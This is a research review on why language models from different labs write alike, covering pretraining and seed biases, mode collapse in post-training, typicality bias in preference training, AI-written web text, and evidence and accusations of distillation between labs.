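Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a similar ordering without a classifier. They used the probabilities that each model assigns to the same 10,000 texts to estimate how far apart the models are. Pythia models that differed only in seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, and Pythia models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 apart. The median was 0.40 between a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between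 two randomly chosen models of the same type (such as Llama 3), and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. The values are approximations, so their order is more informative than their exact size.

Size also has a modest effect in finished chat models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could tell the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 apart in only 61.4% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They picked the correct family out of eight in 81.4% of cases, where guessing would give 12.5%.

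The effect of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is less clear. The split may affect which patterns a real model learns easily, although a perfect model would give a given text the same probability however it was split. Fehlauer and colleagues could not compare models with different vocabularies token by token, and Suzuki and colleagues used one tokeniser for all the models they trained, so neither group measured this effect.

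### Why the random seed leaves a trace

A language model predicts some tokens more often than others even before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained networks of 1.2 billion parameters 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. One network predicted the same token for 6.35% of the sequences. Another, with a different seed, predicted a different token for 10.2%. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give each token 0.002%.

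The cause is the nonlinear functions inside each layer, which treat positive and negative values differently and so push the internal representations of all inputs in a common direction. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, strengthen this push. The initial weights determine its direction and therefore which tokens become more likely. The effect depends on the network's design, and in a small Llama-style network no token exceeded 0.09%.

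Training hides most of a model's initial preferences. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.006 between a model's initial preferences and its later ones. Their statistical test still matched each of four trained models to its own initial weights and not to the others', although all four had learned from the same data in the same order. The test needs the model's internal values or raw token scores on random inputs, so an investigator with only ordinary text can't use it.

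### Whether shared preferences exist before instruction tuning

If pretraining is the source of the similarity, base models should already have the preferences that chat models show. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in several steps.

The developers of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model families released a version of each model after every stage of post-training. Each version answered each of the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. After instruction tuning, the average similarity among one model's answers was 0.79 and 0.81 for the two OLMo models and 0.71 and 0.73 for the two Tülu models. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the average was between 0.81 and 0.84 for all four. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage.

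Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already established after instruction tuning. This is convincing for OLMo 3, where later training raised scores by at most 0.04. It is less convincing for Tülu 3, where later training raised them by 0.08 to 0.10. The Tülu 3 scores after instruction tuning are also close to the 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, although the two studies' scales may not match exactly.

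Next, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 general instruction-and-answer examples plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the comparisons the researchers were watching for. The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each test topic. It favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the answers. A different sentence pattern, "Like [comparison], [topic] is", produced similar but weaker preferences.

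They then added a single metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was the model's existing favourite, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1–12%. The model did not adopt implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich or language as a potluck, and mostly kept its old favourites. For time, the sandwich began to appear only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

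Finally, Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models, with no fine-tuning. The models continued "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" in varied ways. Their answers were much more uniform when the researchers added three familiar metaphors as examples or started with "Sure! Happy to help." For the second method, the table shows each model's most common metaphor.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
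|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A few words that imitate an assistant can therefore make a base model repetitive. This fits the cross-entropy argument, since a model that reproduces its data should give less varied answers where the data are less varied. The metaphors a model favors also depend on the examples in the prompt. When those examples were less conventional, the share of Llama's time metaphors that used a river fell to 27%. Nature-themed examples led to more metaphors about seeds, mist and fog.

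The experiments are good evidence that base models already have conventional preferences that a little tuning can bring out, but weaker evidence that pretraining makes different models alike. All three models had the same leading comparison for only two of the five topics, so much of what the experiments show is repetition within each model.

Instruction tuning can introduce preferences as well as amplify them, since five to seven copies of a metaphor were enough to introduce one. Commercial tuning sets are far larger and could repeat a preference thousands of times. Training passed over the data 14 times, so even the "single" metaphor was repeated 14 times. Claude wrote the added metaphors, so the 30 format examples may have taught a literary style along with the sentence pattern.

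Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may also arise from the training objective. They did not examine the pretraining data in detail, but in a preliminary analysis they found that how often a comparison appears in the data does not by itself predict whether it will dominate. Metaphors are also a favourable test, since English has stock comparisons for time and doubt but no stock answer to most requests for advice or a business plan. Five topics and one fine-tuned model can't show how much of the similarity in ordinary answers comes from pretraining.

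### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice tests provide evidence from a different task. Good models will agree on correct answers whatever their training, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

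Kim and colleagues found that agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after they controlled for company and architecture. That would be expected if better models fit similar data more closely, including its misconceptions. But random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Accurate models will also agree on a supposed mistake if the answer key itself is wrong. The researchers did not measure how much training data the models shared, so the result is consistent with the pretraining explanation but does not rule out others.

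### AI-written text in new training data

Pretraining data increasingly include text written by earlier models. People publish this text on the web, crawlers collect it, and developers train new models on it. Unlike distillation, this can happen unintentionally.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages and about 6% on university and US government sites. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of two detectors, partly by checking how often each one flagged pages from before 2022. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

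A developer's training set may not contain the same share of AI text as the crawl, because filters remove most pages, but much AI text passes them. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) counted only English pages that passed a quality filter designed for training data. Among sites with enough such pages, 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The researchers consider this a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

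Some filters may even favour AI text. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, reports that the filter for the widely used DCLM dataset was trained with synthetic instruction data and popular explanatory Reddit posts as its examples of good text. Web pages that resemble a chatbot's answers therefore probably score well.

Even crude machine text occasionally gets through the filters on pretraining data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page of the meaningless text that some websites generate to trap crawlers. Its reproduction of FineWeb's filtering keeps about 3% of such pages, and fluent AI prose should be much harder to remove.

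Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. If all developers train on the same mixture of AI text, their models may pick up the same habits, including phrases that once identified a single popular chatbot. No one knows how much this has already happened. Researchers could test it directly by training one pair of models on a web crawl from before chatbots spread and an otherwise identical pair on a crawl from after, then comparing how similar the two models in each pair are and how easily they can be told apart.

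## What instruction tuning and preference training contribute

Post-training, which covers instruction tuning and preference training, makes a model's answers less varied. Researchers have long known about this effect, which they call mode collapse (the mode is the most likely answer). By 2024, Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts, as recounted in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Most of this research looks at one model at a time, so it leaves open whether post-training also makes different companies' models more alike, and whether it makes them harder to tell apart.

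### Where a model loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tracked 13 versions of Olmo 3, Ai2's open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks ranging from maths problems to stories. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured variety as the average embedding distance between those answers.

Ai2 post-trains the same base model in three ways. The Think models learn from 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learn from a broader set that includes answers from several GPT models. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check (RLVR). The RL-Zero models skip instruction tuning and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

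| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and each ended with about a third of the base model's variety, but they lost the rest at different points. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the data. In their account, the Think data came from two teachers with a narrow range of answers, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The design can't fully establish this, because Ai2 started the Instruct models from the instruction-tuned Think model. The broader Instruct data were restoring variety that the narrow Think data had already removed.

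Instruction tuning need not have this effect. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it pulls the model towards the distribution of its examples, however wide or narrow that is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors.

Olmo 3's outputs mainly lost variety in meaning. In the Think models' stories, the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On some tasks, most of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on a coding test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Turning off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning did not restore the variety.

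*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of DPO by testing models just before and just after it. The researchers gave several copies of each model two-choice questions about common misconceptions and calculated how strongly the copies' errors correlated. DPO raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

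Begin and colleagues describe this as a monoculture and argue that preference training pushes models towards shared answers. However, their before-and-after comparison covers only copies of the same model. In a separate test of four finished models from different families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. They did not measure how much preference training contributed to the 0.40, so the experiment is good evidence about repetition within a model but weak evidence about similarity between companies' models.

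Post-training can remove almost all randomness even when the prompt asks for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts asked for a choice between options with equal probability, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to one. A preference this strong can help identify a model only if other models favour a different option.

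### What preference training optimises

RLHF balances a high reward against staying close to a reference model, which is usually the model that instruction tuning produced. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for that answer, and π(y) its probability under the model in training. The training procedure tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

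The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the positive number β sets how severe it is. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergence combines the two terms into

−β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a distribution that does:

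π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, so the best model is π*, which makes the divergence zero. Researchers usually write it as π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of about 2.7, and if it is higher by 3β, they rise by a factor of about 20. The DPO loss comes from the same formula, so in theory it has the same optimum, though real training only approximates it.

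When raters like answers that the reference model seldom gives, training with this formula can spread the probabilities out instead of making the model more repetitive. It will still generally move the model away from the way people answer. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested this by training models on one pool of human-written answers with different weights. Giving extra weight to the answers people preferred made the models worse at predicting new human answers than equal weights did, in all four combinations of model and dataset. So did giving extra weight to the answers people disliked.

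### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters themselves make collapse likely, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so has no effect on the result. Here r_true(y) is how useful the answer really is, and α is how strongly raters favour text that the reference model considers likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

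π* ∝ π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving π_ref^γ, rescaled to sum to one. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones. This is like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but applied to whole answers rather than single tokens. Typicality bias then acts as a tie-breaker, which matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

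Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more probable answer received the higher helpfulness rating. The more probable answer tended to be rated higher, with an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

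This is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, although equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. It is much weaker evidence about the size of γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the fit used the log-probability per token. On a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average is a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1 and the reward had the same scale as the ratings, γ would be about 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token one. The theory also uses the base model as the reference, but developers usually start preference training from an instruction-tuned model. The bias then tilts the instruction-tuned model's distribution towards answers that are likely under the base model.

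### A worked example with three answers

Suppose that a prompt has three equally useful answers. Model A gives them with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and Model B with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The chance that both give the same answer is

0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.37.

Their total variation distance is 0.05, so the best test on a single answer is barely better than a coin toss. Now let γ be 3, which requires α to be twice β. Cubing Model A's probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which sum to 0.160. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The table shows this case and three others.

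| Case | Model A | Model B | Chance of the same answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Typicality bias, γ = 3 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Typicality bias, γ = 10 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| No bias, both labs reward the third answer | 0.10, 0.06, 0.83 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
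| No bias, A's lab rewards the third answer and B's lab the first | 0.10, 0.06, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

With γ at 3, the models agree more often and are easier to tell apart. If A is the source, the average evidence from one answer rises from about 0.006 to 0.050 nats. An investigator would need about 75 independent answers to reach odds of 40 to 1, down from about 570. Sharpening makes the models easier to tell apart because it magnifies small differences in preference. Model A originally favours the first answer over the second by 1.7 to 1 and Model B by 1.3 to 1. Cubing the probabilities raises these ratios to 4.6 to 1 and 2.1 to 1.

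The models become harder to tell apart again if the bias is extreme. The total variation distance is already falling at γ = 10 and would be below 0.01 at γ = 20, because both models would nearly always give the first answer. Swapping Model B's first two probabilities, so that the models start with different favourites, and then applying γ = 3 leaves the chance of agreement at 0.35 but raises the distance from 0.15 to 0.48. Both situations occur, since the three base models that Fortier and colleagues tested shared a favourite metaphor on only two of five topics.

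The last two rows assume that raters have no typicality bias and that a lab's favoured answer earns an extra reward of 3β. The models become more alike and almost impossible to tell apart if both labs favour the same answer, but a single reply is usually enough to identify the model if they favour different ones.

### Two model families compared at each stage

Qiu and colleagues looked for these effects by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages of post-training, using 263 prompts. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after instruction tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. After DPO, the answers also matched more closely at the sentence level and shared more wording.

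During instruction tuning, the models came to differ markedly in their use of headers, stock openings and stock closings, and these differences had grown further by the end of RLVR. The models became more alike in how densely they used lists. Differences in vocabulary variety grew after DPO and then shrank after RLVR. Preference training thus made the content of the answers more similar while leaving, and sometimes strengthening, features that could identify the model.

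The fall in embedding distance overstates how far the two models moved towards each other, because part of it comes from each model's own outputs becoming more alike. Fortier and colleagues' scores for the same families suggest that the average distance between outputs from the same model fell by roughly 0.04 to 0.07 between instruction tuning and the final versions. That would account for about half or more of the total fall of 0.088, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different embedding models.

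Qiu and colleagues also had only one pair of models, and Ai2 post-trained both. The base models came from different developers, since Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The result may therefore show what happens when one lab applies similar preferences to two base models, and two competing labs might get a different result. The base models do not provide a clean baseline, because they needed worked examples in the prompt to answer properly.

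Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, compared model families from different developers, using OLMo-2 and Zephyr (a chat model built on Mistral 7B). They had the model from each training stage write 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured surprise, the average of −ln p per token, where p is the probability that another model gives to the token. Lower surprise means a more predictable story.

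Scoring each family's stories with the other family's base model tests whether the stories became more predictable in general. Instruction tuning reduced their unpredictability under that model by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. Nearly all of the general shift towards predictable prose therefore came from instruction tuning.

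They also measured how much more probable a story was under its own family's trained model than under that family's base model. Any heavily trained chat model might assign such prose a higher probability, so they subtracted the same measure for the other family. For OLMo-2's stories, the remaining, family-specific difference rose from 0.264 nats per token after instruction tuning to 0.542 after DPO. Across all stages, the family-specific part made up about 68% of the change in OLMo-2 and 46% in Zephyr.

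Post-training thus added both a chatbot style shared across families and a style particular to each family. In OLMo-2, DPO mainly added to the family-specific style. The overall percentages are probably too high, because some of the scoring models had written the stories they scored, and a model predicts its own stories well. This problem does not affect the two OLMo-2 values for instruction tuning and DPO. The finding is also consistent with classifiers separating instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models.

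In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) infers that post-training neither creates nor worsens models' departure from human style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a collection of mostly human text. Averaged over the features, this ratio did not differ significantly between four instruction-tuned models and their base models. Mahapatra contrasts this conclusion with Kirk and colleagues' finding on variety.

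The results do not support that inference. The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four models, rising by 1,194% in OLMo-1B, 174% in Llama 3.2 3B and 138% in Mistral 7B, and it fell by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B. The p-values were between 0.26 and 0.89. The tests could not detect changes of this size because a few features vary enormously. Headers were about 2,100 times as frequent in the tuned OLMo model as in the reference text, and they account for over 80% of that model's average. The study also measures each model's distance from human text, so it could not show whether the models had become more similar to one another.

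### Whether labs train towards the same preferences

In the worked example, the result depends on whether two labs reward the same answers. Open models have some documented overlap in the sources of their preference data. The Olmo 3 Instruct models learned partly from preference pairs judged by GPT models, according to Karouzos and colleagues. One of the models in Begin and colleagues' experiments learned from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI ratings. Leading commercial labs do not publish their preference data, so the extent of any overlap among them is conjecture.

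Labs might also end up with similar rewards without sharing any data, because AI judges tend to agree. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three AI judges comparing pairs of answers agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. All three favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in more than 60% of cases. This bias explains little of the agreement, since two independent judges that each picked the second answer 60% of the time would agree in only 52% of cases.

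The judges' other biases could affect style more directly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists known biases towards long answers, attractive formatting, citations and flattery. If many labs use such judges, their models may all learn to write long, well-formatted answers.

A preference for predictable text might spread in the same way. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which AI judges scored easily predicted text higher than people did. In their own experiment, though, post-training hardly changed this preference. They estimated that it made no judge even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable of two stories when asked which was better. With only ten prompts, they could not exclude an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order. For small models like these,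 the evidence better supports convergence through a shared preference for length than through a growing preference for predictable prose.

Public leaderboards may add to the pressure to converge, since many rank models by AI judges' verdicts. Labs that tune their models to climb the same leaderboard would be training them towards the same judge's preferences. This effect is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how much it contributes to the similarity between commercial models.

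Each lab's own guidelines should instead make its model more distinct. A company decides how warm its model should sound, when it should refuse and how much formatting it should use, and can build those decisions into its example answers, its instructions to raters or its reward. The formula implies that different rewards will make the models differ, as in the last row of the table. How much real guidelines do this is also conjecture, because comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of everything else the companies do differently.

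The formula also suggests why content could converge while greetings and sign-offs diverge. Labs probably agree broadly on what makes an answer accurate and useful, so their rewards favour similar content. They may have no strong view on whether an answer should begin with "Sure!" or end with an offer of further help. Where the reward doesn't favour one style over another, each model keeps the habits it acquired in instruction tuning, and any typicality bias strengthens them.

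## How distillation passes one model's style to another

Developers often take their instruction-tuning examples from another model instead of writing them, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3's Think models. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's writing habits along with its knowledge, so two companies' models may write alike because one was trained on the other's output.

### What the student learns from the teacher's answers

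The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, stores the answers and trains the student to make those answers more probable. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

−Σ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where q is the student's probability for each token yₜ that the teacher wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of the web, so it pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

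The loss gives a greeting as much weight as a fact. Suppose that the teacher opens 40% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the untrained student opens only 2% that way. The mismatch costs the student

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.98) ≈ 1.20 − 0.29 ≈ 0.90 nats

per answer, and training reduces that cost by moving the student towards the teacher's opening. Raising the probability of one correct word from 40% to 99% would save about the same amount. Openings, headings and sign-offs also recur across thousands of answers, whereas most facts appear in only a few, so the student gets far more practice at the style.

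Many developers discard the teacher's wrong answers before training the student. This improves what the student learns about the subject but has little effect on its style, because the teacher also wrote the remaining answers. An outside lab usually has only the teacher's text, while a company that distils its own model can also use the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token, which gives the student much more information per answer.

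Some ways of using a teacher model pass on less of its wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student trained on such grades learns which of its own answers Claude prefers, as in preference training, without seeing Claude's prose. Labs also had Claude generate tasks for reinforcement learning. The number of exchanges between a lab and a teacher therefore does not reliably predict how much of the teacher's style the student will pick up.

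### Experiments on inherited style

Sun and colleagues tested the effect with two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. If the classifier misidentified each model equally often, an investigator would have needed two texts before the tuning, and about 47 after it, to identify the model with odds of 40 to 1.

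The second experiment reversed the arrangement, using one base model and two sets of tuning data. The researchers collected answers to the same prompts from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, then fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the tuning data affected a model's style much more than the base model did.

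Sun and colleagues conclude that each student kept its teacher's characteristics. That is the most likely explanation, but the 98.9% result shows only that the students differed from each other. A more direct test would train a classifier on the two teachers and check whether it matched each student to its own teacher. Some trace of the base models may also remain, given the 59.8% result. Commercial labs also put their models through much more training after this stage.

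In a third experiment, they looked for resemblances among finished models. They trained a classifier on answers from five of six models, then recorded which of the five it named for the sixth model's answers. It assigned 82.8% of the answers from xAI's Grok-2 to ChatGPT. It also assigned most answers from Claude and Gemini to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may simply have been the nearest available choice.

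Such a test also cannot show which model learned from the other. With ChatGPT left out, the test attributed 55.9% of its answers to Microsoft's Phi-4, a model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. But GPT-4o, the ChatGPT version tested, came out months before Phi-4, so it could not have learned from Phi-4.

### Recent models that resemble Claude or GPT

Similar confusions have appeared among much newer models. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether frontier models could name the lab behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces without a list of candidates. The table shows how often the three strongest detectors named the right lab, based on about 75 texts from each model.

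| Model (2026 release) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January) | 93% | 51% | 17% | Claude or GPT |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 77% | 29% | 8% | Claude or GPT |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Claude |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Claude |
| Qwen3.6 27B (April) | 89% | 68% | 29% | Claude or GPT |
| Qwen3.8 27B (August) | 1% | 3% | 1% | GPT |
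| Qwen3.8 Max (September) | 0% | 0% | 0% | GPT |
| MiniMax M2.5 (February) | 7% | 0% | 1% | Claude |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | 0% | 0% | 0% | GPT |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (October) | 0% | 0% | 0% | GPT |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 5% | 1% | 0% | GPT |

All three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two newer MiniMax models to GPT. The change within the Kimi and Qwen families is the most informative result, because Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised their earlier releases well. It rarely recognised any GLM or MiniMax model, so its results don't allow the same comparison for those two families.

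### Whether the detectors were falling back on familiar labs

The researchers suspect distillation, but a detector might also name a famous lab whenever it doesn't recognise the writer. Kimi K3 came out after Fable 5.2's June 2026 knowledge cutoff. Fable 5.2 also names the famous labs too often. It was right only 51% of the time when it answered Anthropic and 39% when it answered OpenAI.

The researchers accept this explanation for most of the open-model texts that the detectors attributed to Claude. For example, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude but found few of Claude's distinctive traits in them.

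A model's newness alone does not explain the errors. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it. A detector can evidently recognise a new model that still writes like its predecessors.

The researchers also analysed the reasons the detectors gave for each answer. They counted a feature as a lab's trait if the detectors cited it at least twice as often when naming that lab as when naming others. All three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also cited closing quotations and endings that return to the opening, while Gemini 4 Argon cited spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. The detectors found these traits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

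A detector that had already labeled a text as Claude's might report Claude-like traits that aren't there to support that label. The Kimi K2 result counts against this, since two detectors attributed most of those texts to Claude but reported far fewer of Claude's traits in them.

The stylometric check avoids the problem because it doesn't use the detectors at all. It relies on Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in authorship studies, computed here from the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The researchers put every feature on a common scale and averaged it over each model's texts. The distance between models A and B is then

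Δ(A, B) = (1/166) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|,

where zᵢ is a model's average on feature i, measured in standard deviations.

Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases, except for Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, whereas these labs' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. Averages over fewer texts are noisier, so the half-sample figure is probably too high a floor, and small differences may well remain. Across all the models outside the three largest labs, the closer a model was to Claude rather than GPT on this measure, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude (rank correlation 0.85).

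Recent models might also look like Claude or GPT because they all share the dense style that Clark and colleagues described. To test this, the researchers used six measures of that style to predict each feature, removed the predicted part, and recalculated the distances from what was left. In all three kinds of text, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, so the shared style may account for about half of that shift. GLM-5.3's shift towards Claude shrank to 71%, and the shifts towards GPT barely changed.

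These checks make it hard to dismiss the resemblance as guesswork by the detectors, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. A model could also pick up Claude's style from web pages Claude wrote or from training examples bought from the same data suppliers, and the experiment controlled for neither.

### What is on record about distillation between labs

The firmest evidence is testimony from xAI's founder, Elon Musk, who said in court on 30 April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to the transcript cited in *Frontier models need only one text*. His testimony makes Grok 4.7's resemblance to GPT less surprising, but it does not establish how xAI trained that version, which came out almost five months later.

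The claims about Chinese labs come from their accusers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is common and legitimate, and that labs regularly distil their own models, but it says these labs broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

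To support these attributions, Anthropic cites IP addresses, payment and timing patterns, request metadata, and reports from other companies, not how the labs' models write. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

This is a different kind of evidence from the detectors' answers, so agreement between the two carries some weight. But outsiders can't inspect the underlying logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs and supports the chip export controls that it says these campaigns undermine. Fox News reported that Anthropic could not say precisely how much the labs' models had improved, although a company representative called the gains "substantial".

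Anthropic made further accusations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that the accusations covered seven Chinese labs and that Anthropic called the operation linked to Alibaba the largest.

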